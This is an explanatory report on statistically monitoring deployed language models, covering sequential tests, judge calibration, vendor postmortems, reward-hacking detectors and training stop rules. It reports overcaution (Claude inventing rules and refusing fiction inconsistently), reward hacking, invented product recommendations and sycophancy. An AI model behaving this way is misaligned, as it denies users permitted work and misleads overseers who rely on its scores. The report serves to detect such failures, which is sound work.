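The sample-size formula assumes that the team analyses the data once, when the planned sample is complete. A team that monitors a live product checks the results every day, and each check is another chance to mistake noise for a real fall. Johari and Pekelis explain in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that this makes ordinary p-values unreliable.

Sequential tests solve this problem, and a bet with play money shows how. A program starts with one unit and bets that satisfaction has fallen below 80%. For each user, $x_i$ is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 otherwise, and the program multiplies its money by

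$$e_i = 1 + \lambda\,(0.8 - x_i)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each satisfied user multiplies the money by 0.9 and each dissatisfied user by 1.4. If satisfaction is still 80%, the average multiplier is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.4 = 1$, so the bet is fair and the program has no reason to expect a profit. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits how often it can get rich by luck:

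$$P\left(\text{the money ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

If the team raises an alarm at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the team checks the results. If satisfaction falls to 70%, the money grows by nearly 3% per user and typically reaches 20 units after about 110 users. The team can choose $\lambda$ as the test runs, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

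Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. Another version, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, is common in A/B testing. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its formula, which can be written as

$$\Lambda_n = \int h(\theta)\,\frac{L_n(\theta)}{L_n(0)}\,d\theta$$

$L_n(\theta)$ is the likelihood of the first $n$ results if the true effect has size $\theta$, so the fraction compares how well that effect explains the results with how well no effect explains them. Since nobody knows the true effect, the integral averages the fraction over many possible sizes, with weights $h(\theta)$. The alarm again goes off when this average reaches 20, for a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* (2017) applies this approach to differences between two proportions, as a comparison with a holdback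 group requires.

For a dashboard, the team may prefer a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that these intervals, unlike traditional tests, stay valid under continuous monitoring.

Detectors can differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared several detectors on streams of scores from a language-model judge. One was a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary 5% test each time a score arrives. Li describes it as the industry default. It raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for an e-process. The z-test detected real changes faster, but it raised so many false alarms that a team would soon learn to ignore it.

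### Detecting slow drift

A betting test can become slow to detect a drop in satisfaction if it runs for a long time. With a fixed bet of $\lambda = 0.5$, the test's money shrinks while satisfaction is healthy. After 1,000 users at 80% satisfaction, there would typically be so little money left that detecting a fall to 70% would take about 735 users instead of 110.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting its total drop below zero. Let $d_t$ be how far satisfaction on day $t$ fell short of the holdback group's, in standard deviations of the normal daily noise. Then

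$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ stops small random shortfalls from accumulating. A common choice is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

If satisfaction settles one standard deviation below the holdback group's, the drop is too small to stand out on any single day, but it adds 0.5 to the total on an average day and sets off the alarm after about ten days. A simpler rule that waits for one day three standard deviations below normal would take 44 days on average. If the daily readings are independent and normally distributed, each rule produces a false alarm at most about once every two years.

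CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and the team has to choose $h$ from past data in which nothing went wrong. Li tested the closely related Page–Hinkley detector after setting its threshold on 60 streams of such data. It kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected a subtle change in the judge in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the e-process. On a second dataset the figures were 40% and 83%. These results come from one set of simulated streams and would change with a different threshold, but they suggest running both kinds of detector instead of relying on CUSUM to catch every slow decline.

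No detector can make up for a measure that moves the wrong way. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models whose accuracy fell during long conversations. Their replies became more alike and remained coherent, so automated measures of coherence and stability didn't fall with accuracy, and an alarm for falling scores would have missed the failure. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that a statistically valid detector may not detect errors of meaning, because its guarantee covers only how often it raises an alarm when the measured number hasn't changed.

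### Correcting a biased judge

When direct ratings are scarce, a team may use a language-model judge to estimate satisfaction. More data won't correct the judge's bias, and scoring a million conversations with it gives a very precise wrong answer. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge with a small sample of human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the estimate as

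$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of all conversations that the judge marks as satisfactory. The sum covers the $m$ conversations that also have a human label, and compares the judge's verdict $\hat Y_j$ with the human's $Y_j$.

Suppose a judge marks 85% of 100,000 conversations as satisfactory. In a random sample of 500, it marks 84% as satisfactory, while users mark 72%. The judge overestimates satisfaction in the sample by 12 percentage points, and subtracting this from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

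The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make 500 labels as informative as 100,000. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - b^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's satisfaction rate, $n$ is the number of conversations with only a judge's verdict, $D$ is how often judge and user disagree, and $b$ is the judge's average bias. If they disagree on 15% of conversations in this example, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the 500 labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, it rises to 2.4, and the team would do better to ignore the judge.

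A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The estimate starts from the average human label and moves up or down depending on whether the judge rates the full set of conversations higher or lower than the labelled ones. The data determine how much weight this adjustment gets, from close to 0 for a useless judge to close to 1 for an accurate one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that in large samples this method never has less statistical power than the human labels alone. It can still do badly with very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15, which is enough to run the calculation but far too few to detect a small fall in satisfaction.

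The labels also have to come from a random sample of conversations. If the 500 labels are thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from people who chose to click, the correction will match the judge to those people's opinions, and the estimate will still be wrong for everyone else. A company can deliberately label more of the difficult conversations and adjust for that, because it knows how likely it was to choose each one, but it can't adjust for clicks in the same way without knowing how likely each user was to click.

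### Testing whether a score still means the same thing

*Causal Judge Evaluation* extends this correction to judges that give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, first collect a trusted outcome $Y$ for a small share of responses. They then fit a curve $f$ that converts the judge's score $S$ into the outcome it usually predicts. The curve may rise or stay level but never fall, so a higher score can't predict a worse outcome. An optional version also takes response length into account, since judges often prefer long answers. The final estimate is

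$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L}\left(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\right)$$

where $L$ is the set of responses with trusted outcomes, and $f^{(-i)}$ is a curve fitted without response $i$, so that no response helps to predict its own outcome.

A test of the calibration method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems, one of which had been instructed to be unhelpful. On the other four, 95% confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals did, when they allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve. Calibration made less difference to rankings. The raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores that also took response length into account. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two models even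 if its scores are inaccurate measures of user satisfaction.

The trusted outcome in this test was a score from GPT-5, not a human rating. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that either can predict user satisfaction, which is the kind of outcome Landesberg and Narayan intend the method for.

A useful way to detect reward collapse is to check whether the old curve $f$, which predicts the outcome $Y$ from the score $S$, still works for a new model. The team collects about 50 to 200 trusted outcomes for the new model and calculates the average of $Y - f(S)$. If the average is close to zero, the score still predicts the outcome. If it is clearly negative, the new model's outcomes are worse than its scores predict. In the experiment, three systems passed this test and the unhelpful one failed, with an average of −0.31 for outcomes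 measured from 0 to 1.

If $S$ is a reward model's score and $Y$ is users' own ratings, the same average measures the gap in units of satisfaction. Suppose that, based on earlier releases, the new model's rewards predict that 78% of users will be satisfied, but only 72% are. The shortfall is six percentage points, which is easier to interpret than a gap of 5 standard units. This check would also detect a release where satisfaction rose, but by much less than the rewards predicted.

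A sample of 200 ratings may be too small. Yes-or-no ratings typically vary around the curve with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so with 200 of them the team could reliably detect only a shortfall of about eight percentage points or more. Detecting a three-point shortfall takes about 1,400 ratings.

### When the judge changes

All these calculations assume that the judge stays the same. A company can freeze a reward model that it runs itself, but the provider of a commercial judge may update it without notice. The score could then fall because the product got worse or because the judge became stricter.

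Li uses a set of "anchors", old responses with human labels that never change. The current judge keeps rescoring them while it scores new traffic. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores drift away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. Li runs one e-process on the anchors and another on the product's scores. If the anchor e-process raises an alarm first, or within a set period after the product's alarm, Li concludes that the judge changed.

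In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the stream. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. In a harder test, Li kept the same judge but told it to score more strictly, which made the product appear to get worse. The system correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

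The number of anchors was critical. In a simulated test with only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the product's alarm usually went off long before the anchors' did. As a result, the system wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. An error like this might lead a company to roll back a healthy model. Li's rule also identifies the judge as the cause if both alarms go off together, so the team has to recalibrate the judge before it can find out whether the product got worse too.

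### Harm that an average hides

A product's overall satisfaction rate can rise while some users get much worse answers. For example, a new model might be slightly better at most tasks but much worse at answering health questions.

| Use | Share of conversations | Satisfied, old model | Satisfied, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| Health questions | 5% | 80% | 65% |
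| All conversations | 100% | 80% | 80.2% |

The overall rate improves by 0.2 percentage points, so an alarm based on the average would not go off even with unlimited data. The check on $Y - f(S)$ has the same weakness. Landesberg and Narayan warn that a system can pass it while the score is too high for one group of users and too low for another.

The remedy is to calculate the results separately for each kind of use. Li simulated a fall in quality that affected only helpfulness, and only in creative writing. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the fall, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the traffic, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of judging. The team can use a language model to sort conversations by topic, as Han and colleagues did with prompts in Meta's test.

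Splitting the results by group requires more data. If health questions make up 5% of messages, each of the two models has to answer 30 million messages to collect 1.5 million health questions. Each additional group also adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which almost doubles the sample each group needs. Li's monitor tracked 30 combinations of topic and measure, so each one had to reach 300 units of play money instead of 10 before it raised an alarm. A team therefore can't monitor every group equally well. It makes sense to choose a few in advance, including those where a bad answer does the most damage, and to use denser signals or human review for the smallest.

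Some problems appear in how a model works rather than in what users ask about. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training runs for models that use tools, such as search or code execution. Instability grew in the text that models wrote after a tool call, while the average reward, loss and KL divergence stayed stable. The engineers found it by separating the text written before tool calls from the text written after them and tracking the most extreme 5% of values in each. They reproduced the pattern only on a small scale, and the study concerned training stability, not user satisfaction. The same approach could still help after launch, for example by tracking the lowest rewards as well as the average.

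Comparing satisfaction within groups based on the model's behaviour can mislead in an A/B test, because the new model can change which conversations fall into each group. If it starts using tools for harder requests, satisfaction among conversations with tool calls may fall even though every user gets a better answer than before. Grouping conversations by the user's first request avoids this problem, because the user writes it before the model responds.

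## When the two diverge, is reward hacking the cause?

A large gap between reward and satisfaction after a release shows that something has gone wrong, but doesn't identify the cause. If the cause is reward hacking, people should find the new model's answers worse than the old model's on the same prompts, and those worse answers should receive higher rewards. If either prediction is false, the team has to look for another cause. Otherwise, it may roll back a model that isn't at fault and leave the real problem in place.

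### Comparisons that separate the causes

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Old and new models' answers to the same prompts, rated by people who don't know which is which | People prefer the old answers and the reward favours the new ones |
| Different users or requests | The old model on traffic before and after the change | Satisfaction with the old model falls too |
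| A reward model gone stale on new inputs | Rewards and human ratings for the old model's answers to new prompts | The reward overrates the old model's answers as well |
| A serving fault | The same model and prompts on different servers | Quality differs between servers |
| A changed interface, setting or price | The same model with the change undone for a random group of users | Satisfaction recovers in that group |
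| Raised expectations | Stored answers, rated again by current users | The same answers get lower ratings than before |
| Justified refusals | Human review of refused requests | Satisfaction falls mainly among refusals that reviewers consider correct |

Suppose 80% of users were satisfied before a release. Afterwards, satisfaction is 74% among users on the new model and 75% in the holdback group, which stayed on the old one. Five points of the six-point drop then came from something that affected both groups, such as an influx of new users, and only one came from the new model. In a before-and-after comparison, all six would appear to come from the new model.

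The reverse test is to run the new model on old prompts. The original users can't react to the new answers, so the team has to pay people to compare them with the stored ones. If these raters prefer the new model on old prompts and the old model on new prompts, the new model has become better at what people used to want from the product and worse at what they want now.

A stale reward model could also explain this divergence, and it is easy to confuse with reward hacking because the reward is wrong in both cases. In reward hacking, training moves the model's answers towards ones that the reward model overrates. A reward model goes stale when users start asking about things it never learned to judge, so it will probably misjudge both the old and new models' answers to those requests. The company can fix staleness by collecting preferences on the new requests, but it may have to withdraw a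 model that is reward hacking.

A product's users can change quickly. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, began as a tool for programmers, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports OpenAI's claim that use by non-developers grew 137-fold. OpenAI sells the product, but if the figure is even roughly right, a reward model trained on programmers' requests would soon be scoring many requests of a kind rare in its training data.

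Users in the holdback group may read about the new model and become less satisfied with the old one, which would hide part of a real decline. The difference between the groups also includes the effects of anything else that changed along with the model, such as the servers or the system prompt.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

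| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software that picks the next token sometimes discarded the most probable one | From 4 September |

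Misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

A fault in a small share of requests can reach a large share of users because people send many messages. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The routing was in fact "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later ones in the exchange usually did too. Some users therefore had a very bad experience while most noticed nothing, and an average over all requests would barely have moved at first.

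Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that occasionally picks a wrong token can still solve a test problem. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic wasn't running them continuously on the production systems where the misrouting occurred. The compiler bug was especially hard to catch because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

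The complaints were hard to interpret. The early ones looked like normal variation in feedback, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

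The corrupted output and the compiler bug didn't affect Anthropic's models on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Behavior learned through reward hacking would appear on every server that runs the model, so a fault confined to some servers points to the infrastructure. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations to tell working installations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

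This is Anthropic's own account and contains no satisfaction figures, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the dissatisfaction came from the three faults. It also doesn't say whether a reward model was scoring live answers. If one was, it might well have given garbled text a low score, in which case reward and satisfaction would have fallen together.

### Product changes at Anthropic

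In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code again. This time the cause was three changes to the product, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained in April. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected, which helped rule out the models as the cause.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays at medium effort in its tests, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to make this clearer, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

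The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer to it later. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes made users reach their usage limits faster.

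The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It only appeared in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to measure their effects and ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A monitor that counted long answers as a sign of reward hacking would have recorded this change as an improvement.

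Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. Removing one change at a time while keeping the model fixed separates such causes, and this is much easier if the company hasn't released several changes at once. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets. It also promised gradual releases with a waiting period for changes that might make the model less capable.

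### When no single cause explains the complaints

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. Users had been reporting worse results since around the launch of the new GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September, but the main product metrics and staff's own use showed no sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems and a change in how people used the product, but no single large problem.

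The team tested one hypothesis at a time:

- **Hardware.** Engineers trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention from features of each request, such as the server cluster, operating system and software version. These gave some support to evaluations that had found slightly worse performance on older hardware, which OpenAI then removed.
- **Long conversations.** When a conversation gets too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. More sessions were using this feature over time, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary.
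- **A sampling bug.** Codex sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. This affected less than 0.25% of sessions.
- **Changes to prompts, web search and the API.** None of these had made the model worse. The team did find that two extra line breaks had crept into each request, but concluded that they made no difference.

The finding about long conversations reflects both a change in use and a weakness in the product. Users' results could have got worse even if the model stayed the same, because more users were relying on a feature that worked badly. A test on a fixed set of short prompts would not have shown this.

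The investigation also missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security change that reached users on 1 October 2025 and altered the settings Codex passed to the programs it ran. The fault caused no obvious error messages and appeared only in the public version of Codex on certain computers. Fitch, an outside user, reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it that month. The fault can't explain complaints from September, but it shows that a dedicated team working full-time for a week can miss a real cause. A failed search for other causes is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking.

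### Reading the responses

Human review is the most direct way to find out why an answer earned a high reward but displeased its user. In Abahana's experiment with small language models, a user asked about tax software, and at one point in training the model named real products. Later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't appear to exist. The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. A server fault or a change in expectations would not explain a higher reward for invented products.

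Reviewers need a comparison group, because every model produces some answers that score well but leave users dissatisfied. Suppose they read 200 high-reward, low-satisfaction answers from each model and find that 60 of the new model's are padded or misleading. That is weak evidence of reward hacking if the old model's figure is 55, but much stronger evidence if it is 15. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what reward it got. The team also has to compare how many high-reward, low-satisfaction answers each model produces in total, since equal samples can't show that difference.

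Refusals need to be reviewed separately. A correct refusal can earn a high safety reward and still get a thumbs-down, so an update that makes a model more cautious can produce figures that look just like reward hacking. But a refusal that annoys users may also be wrong. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer describes asking Claude to help with a story in which aliens deliver documents that contradict some religious claims. Claude refused, even after the writer explained that it was fiction, but agreed when the writer tried the same prompts in a new conversation. The two decisions can't both be right, so reviewers should run a disputed prompt several times before they call a refusal justified.

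Reviewers also need to know which limits the company intended. Some users have accused Claude of sabotaging their work on AI research. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied this, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and then applies them too strictly. He also said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some research capabilities in Claude Fable 5.2. A disappointing answer about AI research could therefore come from a fault or a company decision, and a reviewer can't tell which from the answer alone.

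Asking the model for its reasons won't establish whether reward hacking is the cause. Drew Breunig, a software entrepreneur cited in the same article, points out that a model nearly always apologises after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right.

### Stress-testing the evaluator

Human review is slow, so researchers have built automated detectors of reward hacking. One kind tests what the score responds to. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, take an answer and make five versions with different formatting and the same meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. They make five more that keep the format and change the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information. A judge scores all of them. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are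 the average drops in score after each kind of change, then

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The detector flags an answer when $G$ exceeds 0.6. If an answer scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 6.8 and its reworded versions average 7.6, the drops are 1.2 and 0.4. $G$ is then 0.75, which suggests that the answer owes its score mainly to formatting.

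Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but that is true only if neither drop is negative. In their example of an exploitative answer, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of 1.63. $G$ can also be high when formatting has only a slight effect. The reworded versions have to pass a check that they still mean much the same as the original, so a good judge should score them almost the same, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ will be small. A team that uses the test should therefore look at the size of $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ as well as $G$.

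The published accuracy figures come from two papers by Shihab, Akter and Sharma. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), they tested six detectors on video games, simulated robots and other artificial environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. None of the six works by reformatting or rewording anything, and the study included no language models. In their 2026 paper, they repeat these figures as the stress test's results outside language models.

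To test detection in language models, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on four tasks, including summarisation and question answering, and had people label 1,200 pairs of responses. Their detector combined the stress test with a test that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and one that looks for right answers reached by invalid reasoning. The abstract reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures match the results for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The paper's comparison of detector components lists 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which is a better guide because it is close to the average of the eight.

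The stress test catches only hacking that depends on format. Akter and colleagues built sets of 150 examples of other kinds of hacking to measure this limit. The table shows the share that each method caught.

| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation with human scores | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
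| Sycophantic agreement | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

On its own, the stress test would probably have missed a failure like GPT-4o's flattery, because changing the format doesn't remove flattery. The correlation tracker does much better, but it needs human scores for recent answers. In a live product, those scores are the same scarce, biased ratings that made detection difficult to begin with.

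In a training run with GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all runs, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people began to prefer the alternative answers. That gives a developer time to stop training, but it doesn't show how much warning a company would get after launch.

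### Predicting hacking during training

Abahana used his classification of reward and judge movements to compare training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. He ran an aggressive version with no KL penalty, and two versions with a penalty for uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, he scored each response four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, and took the standard deviation $u$ of the scores. The model then trained on

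$$\frac{R - \lambda u}{T}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $T$ is a fixed scaling constant. The idea is that a reward model should be less certain about unusual answers, and those are where over-optimisation does its damage.

Under aggressive PPO, the reward rose while the main judge's score fell in 14.5% of comparisons. With the uncertainty penalty, the share was 11.3% or 10.9%, depending on $\lambda$. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, produced no comparisons in which the scores diverged this way. But Abahana groups DPO with reference models that had no reinforcement learning, and neither score changed in 418 of that group's 512 comparisons, which left little opportunity for reward hacking.

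Abahana also trained a classifier to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before it happened, such as response length, KL divergence and the judges' earlier scores. It caught 79% of the cases, but only one flag in six was correct. The test probably overstates its performance, because the same 64 prompts could appear in both the training and test data. He suggests using the predictions to decide which prompts people should review first, which is a better use than triggering an automatic response when so many flags are wrong.

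### Asking a language model to spot the hack

A simpler approach is to show a language model a transcript and ask whether it contains reward hacking. To test this, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined material from eleven public datasets into one benchmark. They gave six inexpensive commercial models 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each transcript contained reward hacking.

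The main performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response. Random guessing scores 0.5. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best, at 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano did worst, at 0.817. At a threshold of 50, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of clean responses, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Results were worse for long tasks in which a model uses tools. On the two datasets of such tasks, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in length, labelling and types of hacking, so tool use may not be the reason. They also left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which probably excluded some of the hardest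 cases.

Training a detector on known hacks didn't reliably help with unfamiliar ones. For each of the six datasets, Quan and colleagues trained a small model on the other five and tested it on the one left out. AUROC improved on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A company that trains a detector on its own past incidents could make it worse at recognising the next one. Sycophancy wasn't part of the main test because the benchmark includes it only as multiple-choice questions.

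### From labelled data to live traffic

None of these three language-model studies used live traffic or real users' reactions, and their test data contained far more hacking than a healthy product is likely to. People labelled 17.1% of the stress test's examples as gamed, and RH-Detect aims for similar numbers of hacks and clean responses. Suppose only 1% of a live product's answers are hacks. A detector with the accuracy reported in the stress-test paper would catch about 75% of them and wrongly flag 6.2% of clean answers. In a sample of 10,000 answers, it would produce about 75 correct flags and 614 false ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

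Such a detector could still be useful for comparing releases. If the true rate of hacking rose from 1% to 3%, the share of flagged answers would rise from about 6.9% to 8.3%. A team would need about 5,800 answers from each model to detect that increase reliably, according to the sample-size formula for two proportions. The comparison assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same for both models. If the new model uses more headings because they help readers, the detector may flag more of its answers even though hacking has not increased.

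User signals could help test that assumption. The team could compare user satisfaction with flagged and unflagged answers that received similar rewards for similar requests. If users are equally satisfied with both groups, the detector may be reacting to harmless changes in style, or users may not have noticed the fault. Reviewers would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find out which.

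## What thresholds and automatic rollback rules have been proposed?

While reviewers look for the cause of a divergence, users keep getting the new model's answers. A company can limit that exposure by deciding in advance which results will stop a training run, block a release or restore the previous model. Most published rules of this kind apply to training or to ordinary software. The few written for live language-model products were published without evidence that they work.

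### Rules that stop training

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. A program tests each job's model at intervals and keeps a count:

1. If the evaluation score is lower than the previous one, it adds one to the count.
2. Otherwise it resets the count to zero.
3. When the count reaches $k$, it stops the job, frees the hardware and keeps the saved version with the best score.

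The default for RLHF runs is $k = 2$. The score has to come from tests that don't use the reward, because the reward keeps rising in an over-optimised run.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator with 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the model hacked its reward, and its evaluation score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the healthy runs, the score rose to the end, with some noise. The rule stopped 99.3% of the hacked runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacked. A simpler rule stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, and only 57.1% of the runs it stopped were hacked. Another rule stopped runs when the training loss leveled off. It caught 38.3% of the hacked runs, because the loss levels off at about the same time in healthy runs.

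Zhang and colleagues interpret EvalStop's reported false-positive rate of 1.5% as about one healthy RLHF run in seventy. Their comparison with the fixed-point rule suggests a higher figure. That rule stops every healthy RLHF run, yet its reported false-positive rate is 64.5%, so the reported rates must also include other types of jobs. If all of EvalStop's false alarms occurred in RLHF runs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy ones, or one in 43.

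The rule's effect also depends on how often the program tests each model. With a test after every 5% of training, the rule saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval of 15% and less than 1% at 30%. At the default interval, $k = 4$ stopped only 2 jobs, compared with 93 for $k = 2$, because a run that peaks past the halfway point rarely has time for four falls afterward.

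All of these training curves are synthetic. The healthy ones never dip for long and then recover, as a real run might, and the noise in one test is independent of the noise in the next. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does report early stopping in real training, using a reward-hacking detector called MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model did substantially better than one from standard training and also better than one trained with a KL penalty.

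A developer could also stop training when the gap between two judges' scores widens. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't widen the gap, so the developer should set a limit on the change in the gap rather than its size.

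Lee and colleagues count a reasoning model's training run as collapsed if its average reasoning is shorter than a floor, such as 500 tokens on the MATH-500 test, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more training steps in a row. Neither condition would be enough alone, because the training is supposed to shorten the reasoning, and one run that they consider stable finished about four percentage points below its best accuracy.

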